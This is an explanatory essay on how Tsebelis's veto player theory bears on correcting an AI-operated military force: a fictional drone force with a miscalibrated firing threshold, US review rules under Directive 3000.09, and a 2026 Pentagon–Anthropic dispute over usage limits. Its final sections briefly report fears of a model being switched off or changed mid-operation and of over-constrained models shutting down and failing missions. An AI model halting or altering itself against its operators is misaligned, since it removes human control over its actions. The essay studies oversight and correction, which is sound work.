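# Veto players and the difficulty of correcting an AI-operated military force

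## AI-operated forces and the authorities that must agree to change them

A veto player is a person or body whose refusal is enough to block a change. From the 1990s onwards, the political scientist George Tsebelis used the idea to explain why some countries change their laws easily and others hardly at all. He argued that an existing law tends to become harder to replace as more actors with differing aims must consent. Armed forces have begun to hand decisions to artificial intelligence, and several authorities often share control of a single force. If all of them must agree before anyone may alter the AI, a fault could, like a bad law, persist long after people discover it.

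In a hypothetical case, two allied governments use a force of armed drones to guard a stretch of coast. Software scores each approaching boat for the likelihood that it is hostile, and the governments agree that the force may fire without asking a human only when that likelihood is above 90 percent, the force's confirmation threshold. Some months later the supplier updates the model, and the scores become too high. Only about 70 percent of boats with a score of 90 are now hostile. The setting is still 90, but the effective threshold has dropped to about 70, so the force is firing on weaker evidence than anyone authorised.

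The first government wants the model retrained. The second, whose ports the force protects, refuses because no raid has got through since the update and it doubts that a retrained model would do as well. Under their agreement, neither government may change the force alone, so the drones keep operating with the current model.

Both governments here are principals, meaning persons or bodies with authority over the force. A president, a legislature or a military service can be one too. The two governments are also veto players, because the agreement lets either of them block a change. A party can have one role without the other. The supplier has no authority over the drones, but if only its engineers can retrain the model and they decline, it is a veto player. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic has made this possibility less hypothetical. Even an important principal is not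 a veto player if the others may lawfully ignore its objections.

The status quo here is what the force does now, whether or not anyone approved it, rather than what people last agreed on, as in ordinary speech. In the coastal case it is 70, even though nobody agreed to that. The first government could have refused 70 if the second had asked for it at the outset, but now the second can keep it by refusing to sign a change.

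The default outcome is what happens if the principals reach no agreement. It is usually the status quo, as it is here, but a rule can make it something else. For example, the two governments could have written into their agreement that the threshold goes to 100 during any dispute.

Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that departs from what the principals authorised when they fielded the force. The term here includes the effects of faults as simple as badly calibrated scores, although writers on AI safety often reserve it for systems that pursue goals of their own. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions, so a model can start to misbehave when its surroundings change, even if nobody has updated it.

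### Three ways to correct a force

Retraining changes the model's learned parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. For the coastal force, engineers would collect cases that the model scored too high, run the training again, test the result, and load it onto every drone. They cannot find a faulty line of code and rewrite it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, contrasts this with older air-defence systems, which also caused tragic accidents, but investigators could work out afterwards what logic had led to them. The paper describes newer systems as "trained, not programmed", and nobody can reliably predict how they will behave outside the conditions of their training.

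This matters when several authorities must agree, because it seems likely to give a reluctant principal two decent reasons to refuse, though ARI does not make this argument. The retrained model may have faults of its own, so the principal would be exchanging a known problem for an unknown one. And the principal who wants the change cannot point to a faulty line of code, only to statistics about past engagements, which the other side can dispute.

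Reconfiguring changes the model's instructions, its permissions (such as where the drones may fly or which weapons they may use) or its thresholds, without changing its parameters. The two governments could raise the setting above 90 until boats at that score are hostile 90 times in 100. This can be much quicker than retraining, but it works only if the scores still rank the boats roughly by how likely they are to be hostile. If the model gives some ordinary type of fishing boat a score of 99, raising the setting to 95 does not protect the people on board.

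Withdrawing takes the force out of service. Its one great advantage is that nobody needs to understand the fault first. But the force's useful work also stops, and someone else has to guard the coast.

### How far armed forces are AI-operated in late 2026

An AI-operated force is a military unit or system in which AI makes or carries out many decisions that soldiers and staff officers used to make. This is a matter of degree, so a count of such forces would depend on where one drew the line. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what even the narrower term "autonomous weapons" means.

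Some of the change is in staff work, where it is hard to see from outside. Harvard's Belfer Center lists war-gaming, maintenance forecasting, logistical planning and precision targeting in active conflicts among the present uses of AI. *Governing Acceleration* (2026), a commentary in Oxford Political Review, describes systems that merge data from several domains into one operational picture. In these systems, AI ranks the incoming information and generates options for a response, while humans formally keep control. An officer who chooses among three options still makes a decision, but the software has already ranked the reports and generated the options.

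The public figures on weapons are mostly counts of drones. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported in late November 2026 that the US Army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects" (small uncrewed aircraft that troops launch from other aircraft, vehicles or the ground) to 11 divisions and three task forces, with a twelfth division to follow in December. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Army also plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years and expected to deliver tens of thousands of them in 2026. These counts don't show how much the drones rely on AI, since a soldier may steer one by hand from launch to impact. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* reported in April that the programmes aim to let one operator direct several drones at once, but that fully autonomous coordination at scale remained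 a technical challenge, especially where an enemy can disrupt communications. None of these accounts describes an American force that routinely picks its targets and fires without a human's approval, as the drones on the invented coast do. The closest systems in service are the older autonomous air defences that ARI discusses, which work within narrow limits.

Pentagon policy does not rule out an AI-operated force. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. This wording does not require a person to approve each shot. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, rates the directive as good and necessary but too narrow, given how fast the technology has moved. Congress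 may add its own rules. According to the headline of Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel had approved some on AI and autonomous weapons by July, but the panel's vote does not make them law.

Much larger numbers appear in the budget, and they need some care. Reporters have widely cited a request of almost $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG; some documents have "Working Group"), a Pentagon office that looks for promising unmanned systems and works on integrating them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gave the figure as $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), an official document from what was until 2025 the Department of Defense, has $53.6 billion under the heading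 "Drone Dominance". A Pentagon official gave the same $53.6 billion to Task & Purpose, for *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, and described it as covering all unmanned efforts, with up to five years to spend it. The official figure is the safer one, because it comes with a breakdown:

| Part of the request | $ billion | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
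| Asset purchases and industrial signal | 16.85 | Unmanned systems for air, sea and land |
| Counter-unmanned systems | 14.40 | Defences against other people's drones |
| Contested logistics | 13.53 | Supply of autonomous operations under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | Software and controls that let systems work together |
| Force generation | 4.32 | Personnel, exercises, integration and upkeep |

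Less than a third of the money would buy unmanned systems, and over a quarter would pay for ways to shoot such systems down. About 8 percent would go to collaborative autonomy, the budget line that would do most to make a force AI-operated. It includes work on "intent-based tasking", which roughly means that a commander states an aim and the machines work out the steps. The department also wants money to train operators, planners and commanders, so it evidently expects to keep humans in those jobs.

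All of this is a request, and by late 2026 it was in poor shape. The whole $53.6 billion sits inside a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from mid-November, explains that the House had made room for only $60 billion of defence money by that route and that the Senate had not adopted a budget resolution at all. Two weeks later Defense Daily described the prospects as hitting a dead end before Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. A draft bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises, would instead give DAWG an additional $3 billion through the ordinary budget. (Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money in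 October. Oliverio treats that as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the official overview puts the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation package already, so anyone who adds the two together is probably counting much of the same money twice.)

On 30 September, Hegseth also announced plans for a headquarters for such forces, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the top US headquarters for operations, and this one would have a four-star commander. Each service is to set up a component command under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The public announcements do not settle the rules that will determine whether any of these new offices could block a change to a fielded system.

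The budget fight is an example of a consent requirement. Congress has not agreed on full-year funding, so the department runs on a stopgap law that lasts until 11 December. Greenberg Traurig notes that programmes due to begin in fiscal 2027 generally cannot start under that law. Disagreement is now holding back a force that mostly does not exist yet, but once the force is in the field, the same sort of disagreement would tend to protect it from change.

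### The claim in two parts

The first part of the claim is that requiring agreement entrenches whatever an AI-operated force is doing now. A single authority can correct the force with one decision. Each additional veto player can remove options from the set of acceptable changes, which Tsebelis calls the winset, but cannot add any. If the winset becomes empty, the present behaviour lies in what he calls the core, and no change can win agreement. This matters only if the veto players want different things, but that condition seems easy to meet. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026), an essay on the annual US defence authorisation bill, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

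The second part, that agreement entrenches behaviour most when correction is most needed, is more doubtful. Suppose the threshold on the coast had fallen to 20, and the drones had begun to sink both countries' fishing boats. Both governments would want it raised, so neither would veto the change. When a fault is bad enough for everybody, the consent requirement matters little, as one would expect from Tsebelis's reasoning. The second part can therefore hold only in a narrower set of cases, such as when a fault harms some principals and suits others, as a threshold of 70 does, or when one principal in an emergency fears a few weeks without the force more than it fears the fault. War plausibly produces both, because it puts models into conditions that their training did not cover and is a particularly bad time to take a working weapon out of service. Nobody has yet measured this effect.

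Tsebelis wrote about legislation, and no published work appears to have applied his theory to AI-operated forces, so extending it to them is an inference that could fail. A law keeps its wording until someone amends it, but a force's behaviour can shift without a vote after an update or in new surroundings, which would make the problem worse than it is in lawmaking. Armies also have commanders who can order a unit to stop firing immediately, and legislatures have no close equivalent. Such an order could make the problem much milder, provided that it can stand without the consent of every principal.

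## How required consent protects the status quo

Tsebelis derives his results from a few assumptions about what each veto player wants and will accept. Suppose that a single country now runs the armed drones on the coast, and that the confirmation threshold can change only if the military service that operates the drones, the executive and the legislature all agree. The threshold is 75. The service would prefer 70, since each question to a human takes time and raiders are fast. The executive would choose 80. The legislature, which hears from the families of fishermen, would choose 95. These preferred thresholds are the players' ideal points. The coast and the numbers are fictional.

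Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, assumes that a veto player prefers whichever of two options is closer to its ideal point. Each player will therefore accept only a setting that is closer to its ideal than the status quo of 75. The service's ideal is 70, so it will accept settings between 65 and 75. The executive's ideal is 80, so it will accept settings between 75 and 85. The legislature's ideal is 95, so it will accept any setting above 75, up to the scale's maximum of 100.

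Each range starts at the status quo and stretches to its mirror image on the far side of the ideal point. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, draws the ranges as intervals on a line, and the winset is the part where they all overlap. In symbols, if q is the status quo and pᵢ is the ideal point of veto player i, then

W(q) = { x : |x − pᵢ| < |q − pᵢ| for every veto player i }

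The winset of q contains every setting x that is closer to every veto player's ideal point than q is. The formula uses "less than" rather than "less than or equal to", so a player who finds two settings equally good keeps the existing one. This excludes 75, although all three ranges touch it.

The winset is empty here because the service wants a lower threshold and the other two want a higher one. The drones therefore stay at 75, which none of the three would have picked. If the service lost its veto, the executive and the legislature could agree on any threshold between 75 and 85.

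The formula takes q as given, so the service can protect 75 even if it came from a faulty update. (Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, notes that "default outcome" would be the more exact term for q.)

### Which settings nobody can change

The same reasoning applies to any starting threshold from 70 to 95. Raising it would move it further from what the service wants, and lowering it would move it further from what the legislature wants, so one or the other would refuse any change. The core therefore runs from 70 to 95. It includes the executive's favourite, 80, but also thresholds the executive likes less, such as 71.

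The three can agree to change a setting that lies outside the core. At 60, all of them want the drones to ask more often. The service would accept anything up to 80 and the others would go higher, so any setting between 60 and 80 could pass. In this example, a drop to 60 is easier to correct than a drop to 75, for the same reason that both allied governments would have corrected a threshold of 20.

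Tsebelis uses the size of the winset, the set of alternatives that could beat the status quo, as a proxy for how stable a policy is. A larger winset makes the status quo easier to replace, and makes it more likely that one of the alternatives also meets some outside requirement. A small winset allows only small changes, which the players may not bother to make if change takes time or money. Both points seem to apply to an AI-operated force. Engineers may be able to offer only two or three retrained models that pass their tests, and none of these can be adopted if the winset lies between them. And if recertifying the drones takes months of work, nobody will do it to move the threshold from 75 to 76.

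A non-empty winset means that some change could pass, but the players may still fail to find it or run out of time.

### How an added veto player can make no difference

In Tsebelis's theory, adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, but it may leave it unchanged. The new player adds one more condition to the formula above, and that condition may rule out no alternatives. The common summary of the theory, "more vetoes, more stability", is therefore only nearly right.

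The table below shows what happens when one more veto player joins the executive and the legislature and the threshold stays at 75.

| Ideal point of the added player | What it accepts | Winset | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nobody added) | – | 75 to 85 | 80 to 95 |
| 85 | 75 to 95 | 75 to 85 | 80 to 95 |
| 98 | 75 to 100 | 75 to 85 | 80 to 98 |
| 78 | 75 to 81 | 75 to 81 | 78 to 95 |
| 70 (the service) | 65 to 75 | empty | 70 to 95 |

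The player at 85, perhaps an allied government, makes no difference to either column. If the service kept its veto and the ally were added as a fourth veto player, the core would still run from 70 to 95, an effect called absorption. The player at 98 has no effect while the threshold is 75, but it would block a cut from 97 to 94, which the executive and the legislature would both welcome.

A player whose ideal point lies between those of existing veto players is absorbed because each player prefers the setting closer to its own ideal point. Suppose the executive and the legislature both prefer 83 to 75. The midpoint between those settings is 79, so both ideal points must lie above 79. Any ideal point between theirs is also above 79, so a player who holds it must prefer 83 too. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves the same for any number of issues, using a plane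 through the midpoint instead of a number. "Between" then means inside the shape that the existing ideal points enclose. This corrected his 1995 rule, under which a player was absorbed only if it had exactly the same position as another.

His example comes from France, where the president must sign government ordinances but cannot veto laws that parliament passes. When the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, his signature is a formality. President Mitterrand, a Socialist facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign, and the government had to pass the same measures through parliament as laws. The president had the same constitutional power in both situations, but it constrained the government only when he disagreed with the majority.

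This also explains why distance between veto players tends to protect the status quo. Suppose the executive's ideal point shifts from 80 to 77, further from the legislature's 95. Because 80 lies between 77 and 95, a player at 80 would accept anything the two players now accept. The new winset must therefore fit inside the old one, and it shrinks from 75–85 to 75–79. If the legislature instead shifts from 95 to 100, the gap widens by even more, but the winset stays the same because the executive still sets its upper limit.

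The number of signatures on an approval form is a poor measure of how hard a force is to change. Six officials who want roughly the same threshold may be easier to satisfy than two who disagree. Tsebelis warns in the 2002 book that counting veto players can mislead, because a large share of them may be "absorbed", meaning that they add no constraint beyond what the others already impose. He also argues that many veto players with widely separated aims are enough to produce stability, but that having few does not guarantee change.

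### Why a body that votes is a looser lock

The example has so far treated the legislature as one person who wants 95. Real legislatures have members who disagree, and they usually decide by majority. This makes little difference when they vote on a single setting. If three members want 90, 95 and 99, the result is 95, because the members who want 90 and 95 would vote against any increase from there, and the members who want 95 and 99 would vote against any cut.

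This changes when the legislature decides two things at once. Suppose it is also setting how far out to sea the drones may fire, and members care as much about one kilometre as about one point on the threshold. Member A wants a threshold of 93 and a limit of 10 kilometres, member B wants 99 and 10, and member C wants 93 and 18. The current policy is 95 and 12. A single person who wanted exactly this policy would refuse any change, but B and C would both prefer 96 and 13. The change reduces the distance between the policy and B's ideal from about 4.5 to 4.2, and C's from about 6.3 to 5.8, so they outvote A.

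To work out how far a majority could move things in this way, Tsebelis borrows the idea of the yolk from other theorists of voting. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line that has a majority of members on it or to one side, and also a majority on it or to the other side. For three members, it is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of their ideal points. In this case its centre is at 95 and 12 kilometres, and its radius is 2.

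Tsebelis uses the yolk to replace the whole body with one imaginary player at its centre, plus a margin. If the status quo is a distance d from the centre and the yolk has radius r, no majority will support anything further than d + 2r from the centre. A single player at the centre would accept nothing further than d. In the example d is zero, so the legislature might approve some changes up to 4 units away, while a single player would approve none. Many points within the d + 2r limit would still lose the vote.

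The more the members disagree, the larger the yolk tends to be and the more room there is for change. Tsebelis calls agreement among members cohesion, and his third result is that a cohesive veto player is harder to move than a divided one. The effect is usually small because the yolk tends to shrink as the number of members with distinct positions grows, so a chamber of several hundred can be nearly as hard to move as one person.

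Tsebelis applies this argument to the US federal government. He treats the president as an individual with one preferred policy, and the House and Senate as groups whose members differ, so that each chamber may accept some changes a single person in its position would reject. If the status quo lies inside the triangle formed by the three positions, three individuals could not agree on any change. Because two of the three are groups, some small changes may be possible, though there may still be none that all three would accept. Tsebelis suggests that this is why President Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed while modest reforms later passed. The explanation is plausible, but he fitted it to events that had already happened.

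Disagreement has the opposite effect if the body needs more than a simple majority. Suppose five members of the legislature want 76, 78, 95, 97 and 99. By simple majority, the member at 95 decides, and the legislature can agree with the executive on anything from 75 to 85. If four of the five must approve, any increase needs the vote of the member at 78, who will go no higher than 81, so the shared winset shrinks to 75–81. If the two lowest members had wanted 90 and 93, the stricter rule would not have shrunk it. The US Senate is a real example, because ending a filibuster takes three fifths of its members. Absences can also raise the share of votes needed. If a rule requires a majority of all members and a third of them are away, three quarters of those present must agree.

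A change of voting rule can also turn many veto players into one. Until 1987, governments in the European Community's Council of Ministers mostly decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, and Tsebelis reports that hundreds of new laws followed and that the single market was complete within five years. An alliance that shares an AI-operated force could in principle adopt majority voting too, though a government may be less willing to be outvoted on when its drones fire than on product labelling.

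### Who makes the proposal

The winset shows which proposals could pass, but predicting which one will pass also requires knowing who makes the proposal. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013) draws this distinction between the theory's basic result and its more specific predictions. The agenda setter makes an offer that the others can only accept or refuse, so it offers the option it likes best among those they would accept.

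In the earlier case where the service has no veto, the winset runs from 75 to 85. If the executive proposes, it can get its ideal point, 80, since the legislature prefers 80 to 75. If the legislature proposes, it will choose something just under 85, the most the executive would accept. The right to propose therefore shifts the outcome by about 5 points. If the executive's ideal point were 77 instead, the executive would propose 77 and the legislature just under 79, a difference of about 2 points. With the service's veto restored, the winset is empty and it makes no difference who proposes.

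Tsebelis therefore concludes that the agenda setter's power falls as policy becomes more stable. For an AI-operated force, reformers gain little by controlling which changes are proposed if one determined opponent still has a veto. They would do better to look for a way to bypass that opponent, as the French government did.

Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems the legislature usually sets the agenda, because Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. But this argument is about legislation, and he grants that presidents have significant powers of their own in commanding the armed forces and issuing executive orders. A proposal to retrain a fielded model might well start with the executive or with the service's own engineers rather than with Congress.

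### When players refuse an improvement, or change their minds

All the calculations so far assume that a veto player will accept any improvement, however slight, that is worth the trouble. Ganghof doubts this, because an opposition party may prefer failure to a modest success for which the government would get the credit. He measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a player will accept in a new policy, divided by the distance from its ideal to the status quo. Tsebelis assumes a ratio of one for every player.

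Suppose that an opposition party controls the legislature and has a ratio of 0.6. It is 20 points from the status quo of 95, so it will accept a setting no more than 12 points away, which means at least 83. The executive will go no higher than 85. The winset, which would run from 75 to 85 without the service's veto, therefore shrinks to 83 to 85. At a ratio of 0.5 it disappears, and the drones' setting stays the same even though two players want them to fire less readily.

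The ratio can also be above one. Ganghof thinks that junior partners in a coalition may accept small losses to stay in government, and a service on good terms with the executive might behave similarly. With a ratio of 2, the service would tolerate anything within 10 points of its ideal of 70, including the executive's 80, which would end the original deadlock. Letting the ratio vary makes the theory more realistic, but it also makes it possible to explain almost any outcome after the event.

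Another assumption is that ideal points do not change during the argument. Ganghof separates what people want to happen from the policies they favour as a means to it. The service favours a threshold of 70 because it wants to stop raids and believes that a higher threshold would let some through. If trials persuaded it that 80 stops as many, its ideal point would move to 80 and all three bodies would want an increase, with no change in anyone's aims or powers. Ganghof argues that something like this happened after the American tax reform of 1986, when left-wing governments cut top rates even though they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich.

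Evidence could therefore break a deadlock, a possibility the basic model leaves out. It is hard to say how often this would work for an AI-operated force, because the statistics are open to dispute and, as Ganghof notes, people tend to judge evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they already prefer. A service that has publicly defended its drones might be very hard to persuade.

The service's ideal point of 70 is an assumption of the example. In a real dispute, outsiders would have to infer the ideal point from the service's behavior, and their reasoning would be circular if they then used it to explain that same behavior. Ganghof regards this circularity as a permanent danger in case studies of veto players. If a faulty force goes uncorrected, someone can always find a veto player to blame, whether or not a veto was the cause.

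### Buying the service's consent

The most important assumption is that players don't pay each other. Tsebelis also assumes that they give every issue the same weight. Ganghof writes that without these two assumptions, "virtually nothing general could be said" about veto players. If one player cares mostly about the threshold and another mostly about the range, each can give way on the issue it cares less about, and many players may agree quite easily.

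Payments can undo the protection that required consent gives the status quo, as the threshold example shows. Suppose each of the three bodies values a one-point move toward its ideal at $10 million. Raising the threshold from 75 to 80 moves it 5 points further from the service's ideal, so the service would consent in return for more than $50 million in extra budget. The executive and the legislature each gain 5 points, so the change is worth $100 million to them together. If they pay the service $70 million, all three are better off.

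More generally, a deal is possible whenever a change reduces the sum of the three distances. The sum is 5 + 5 + 20 = 30 at 75, 10 + 0 + 15 = 25 at 80, and 30 again at 85, so payments can secure a move from 75 to any setting between 75 and 85. The sum is lowest at 80, so free and reliable payments shrink the core from the whole range between 70 and 95 to that one number.

Even without money, a proposer can sometimes get a similar result by tying two issues together. Suppose the drones may fire only up to 10 kilometres out and all three bodies want 30. The executive makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 20 kilometres and a threshold of 78. If the service weighs a kilometre and a point equally, it will accept, because it gains much more on range than it loses on the threshold. This is consistent with Tsebelis's model, which allows for several issues at once. The tactic fails if the service can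 insist on separate votes.

Tsebelis does not deny that such bargains happen. In his 2002 book, he leaves out cases where a player gets something in return for its consent, such as a promise of getting its way on a later issue, because including them would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. This methodological choice gives no grounds for thinking that a real service would refuse the money.

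Still, there are reasons to expect that trades over a force would often fail, though these are inferences, not findings. The money would have to come from a budget, and budgets have veto players of their own. While the Pentagon runs on a stopgap funding law, an offer of extra money next year is not worth much. A trade between two allied governments would be even harder, because they have no common treasury and each would have to justify the payment to its own voters.

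Payment also encourages objections. Once the service has received $70 million for its consent, it and everyone else with a veto have an incentive to exaggerate how much they want to keep the next faulty setting. The executive may decide that refusing to pay is cheaper in the long run, in which case the drones keep firing at 75 while each side waits for the other to give in.

Agreeing is risky for the service because the threshold rises at once, while the money arrives over several years and a later legislature may cut it. By then the setting would be 80, which is inside the core. To return to 75, the service would need the consent of the executive and the legislature, and neither would have any reason to give it.

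## Who must consent to retraining, reconfiguring or withdrawing a force

In the coastal drone example, the service, the executive and the legislature were assumed to have vetoes. For a real force, an analyst can use Tsebelis's procedure to work out who has one. The analyst first lists the institutions whose agreement the law requires. If a party or lasting coalition controls an institution, the analyst replaces that institution with the party or the coalition's members, since they decide what it will accept. Finally, the analyst removes any absorbed players.

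Tsebelis designed veto player analysis for laws, which mostly need the same consents whatever their subject. With a military force, different people must agree to train a new model, change a setting or ground the drones, so each correction needs its own count of veto players. The table gives the result for a force that the US military operates. It draws on Pentagon rules and court records from 2026, and the entries for commanders and allies are partly inference.

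| Is its consent needed? | To retrain | To reconfigure | To withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department | Yes | Yes | Yes to retire the force, no to halt it for now |
| Commanders | No | No | No, but they can order a halt themselves |
| Congress | Only if the work needs new money or a new programme | No | Only if a law protects the force |
| The supplier | Yes, if nobody else can train the model | Only if its contract or a locked setting stands in the way | No, though replacing its model may be slow |
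| Allies | Only if an agreement gives them a say | Only if an agreement gives them a say | Only if an agreement gives them a say |

Retraining ordinarily requires consent from both the department and the supplier, while reconfiguring requires only one consent. A temporary halt takes a single order, which a superior can reverse. The president has no separate row because he can dismiss the Secretary of War, so the two share one veto. An American force that flies from American ships would have no allied veto player, unlike the two-government force on the coast.

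### The signatures inside the Pentagon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The coastal drones would qualify. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that protect bases or crewed ships by shooting down incoming missiles.

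A modified weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive has no numerical test for "substantially". Raising the threshold from 75 to 80 would probably stay within the approval. A retrained model is harder to classify because its parameters are new, but if the retraining is meant to return the drones to what the officials approved, the service could argue that nothing substantial has changed. The services submit weapons for review, so they seem to make the first judgement, and a working group can advise them.

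Smaller changes still need testing. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, the department must check that any later change has not degraded its critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much further testing is needed. A change that gives the weapon a new operating state may require testing that state, and a change in how it moves between states may require testing the whole system again. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests.

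Before a weapon is fielded, the directive requires the reviewers to verify that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions off. But the directive's approval rules apply to new and modified weapons, and it does not require a service to withdraw a fielded weapon while engineers prepare a correction. A service can keep flying faulty drones without any new signature, but it may need six signatures from four officials to replace their model.

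Each of these officials can formally refuse, but they all answer to the Secretary, and the department can rewrite the directive. If the Secretary wants a threshold of 80 and the Under Secretary for Policy wants 95, the Under Secretary can hold out only as long as the Secretary tolerates it. The table therefore gives the department a single veto. In cases of urgent military need, any of the four may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a separate section. It could speed up the fielding of a faulty weapon as easily as it could speed up a correction.

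A reluctant official can still delay a correction while the fault continues. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because the review has little public history. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no weapon had qualified by then, or those that did had received waivers.

### What Congress can stop

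Two recent defence authorisation acts require the department to inform Congress about autonomous weapons, but neither requires its consent, so neither makes Congress a veto player. Under the act for fiscal 2024, the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The act for fiscal 2025 also requires a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

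Whether Congress must consent can depend on how the work is funded. If engineers can retrain the model with funds that Congress has already voted, they do not need its further approval. If the work counts as a new programme, it generally cannot start while the defence department is running on a stopgap funding law. Congress can also forbid the withdrawal of a force by statute, as it has done with some older weapons.

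Where a correction needs a law, it is safer to count the House, the Senate and the president as separate veto players than to replace them with parties, because American parties are not united enough. Republicans hold the presidency and both chambers until January 2027, so counting by party would give only one veto player. Yet they have been unable to pass their own drone budget, and the filibuster lets the Democratic minority block most bills. Once Democrats control both chambers, the House and Senate may want such similar things that they amount to one player, but the president will probably disagree with them more than he does now.

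### The dispute over Claude

Whether a supplier could have a veto became a public question in 2026. The supplier was Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its large language model, Claude, since 2024. (Directive 3000.09 covers a system like Claude only if it forms part of a weapon.) Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

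Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth directed the Pentagon, in his AI strategy memorandum, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

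Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) summarised the Pentagon's view that the government is responsible for obeying the law and does not need a vendor's code to help it do so.

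On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential, and Judge Lin later held this against the government. Hegseth also said that he had plenty of other vendors and that none of them would ever hold "veto power" over the department.

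Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

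Within hours its rival OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon, which gave the department another supplier. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater", according to an internal memo that a news site later published.

A few days later, the Pentagon made its case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and therefore one of the four reviewers under Directive 3000.09. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also warned that the model could degrade as the company fed it new data, and said that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an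 exception to one of their two limits.

Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the arrangement would have made Anthropic a veto player for one kind of reconfiguration. A commander who wanted to widen Claude's permissions during an operation would have had to work under the existing ones until the company agreed.

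### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in two different courts, which is how it won one case and lost the other.

The California case concerns the designation under a 2010 defence procurement law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Judge Lin blocked all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had stretched a law Congress wrote for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still buy AI from other companies.

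The case in Washington concerns the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges were unwilling to manage how the department obtained vital AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

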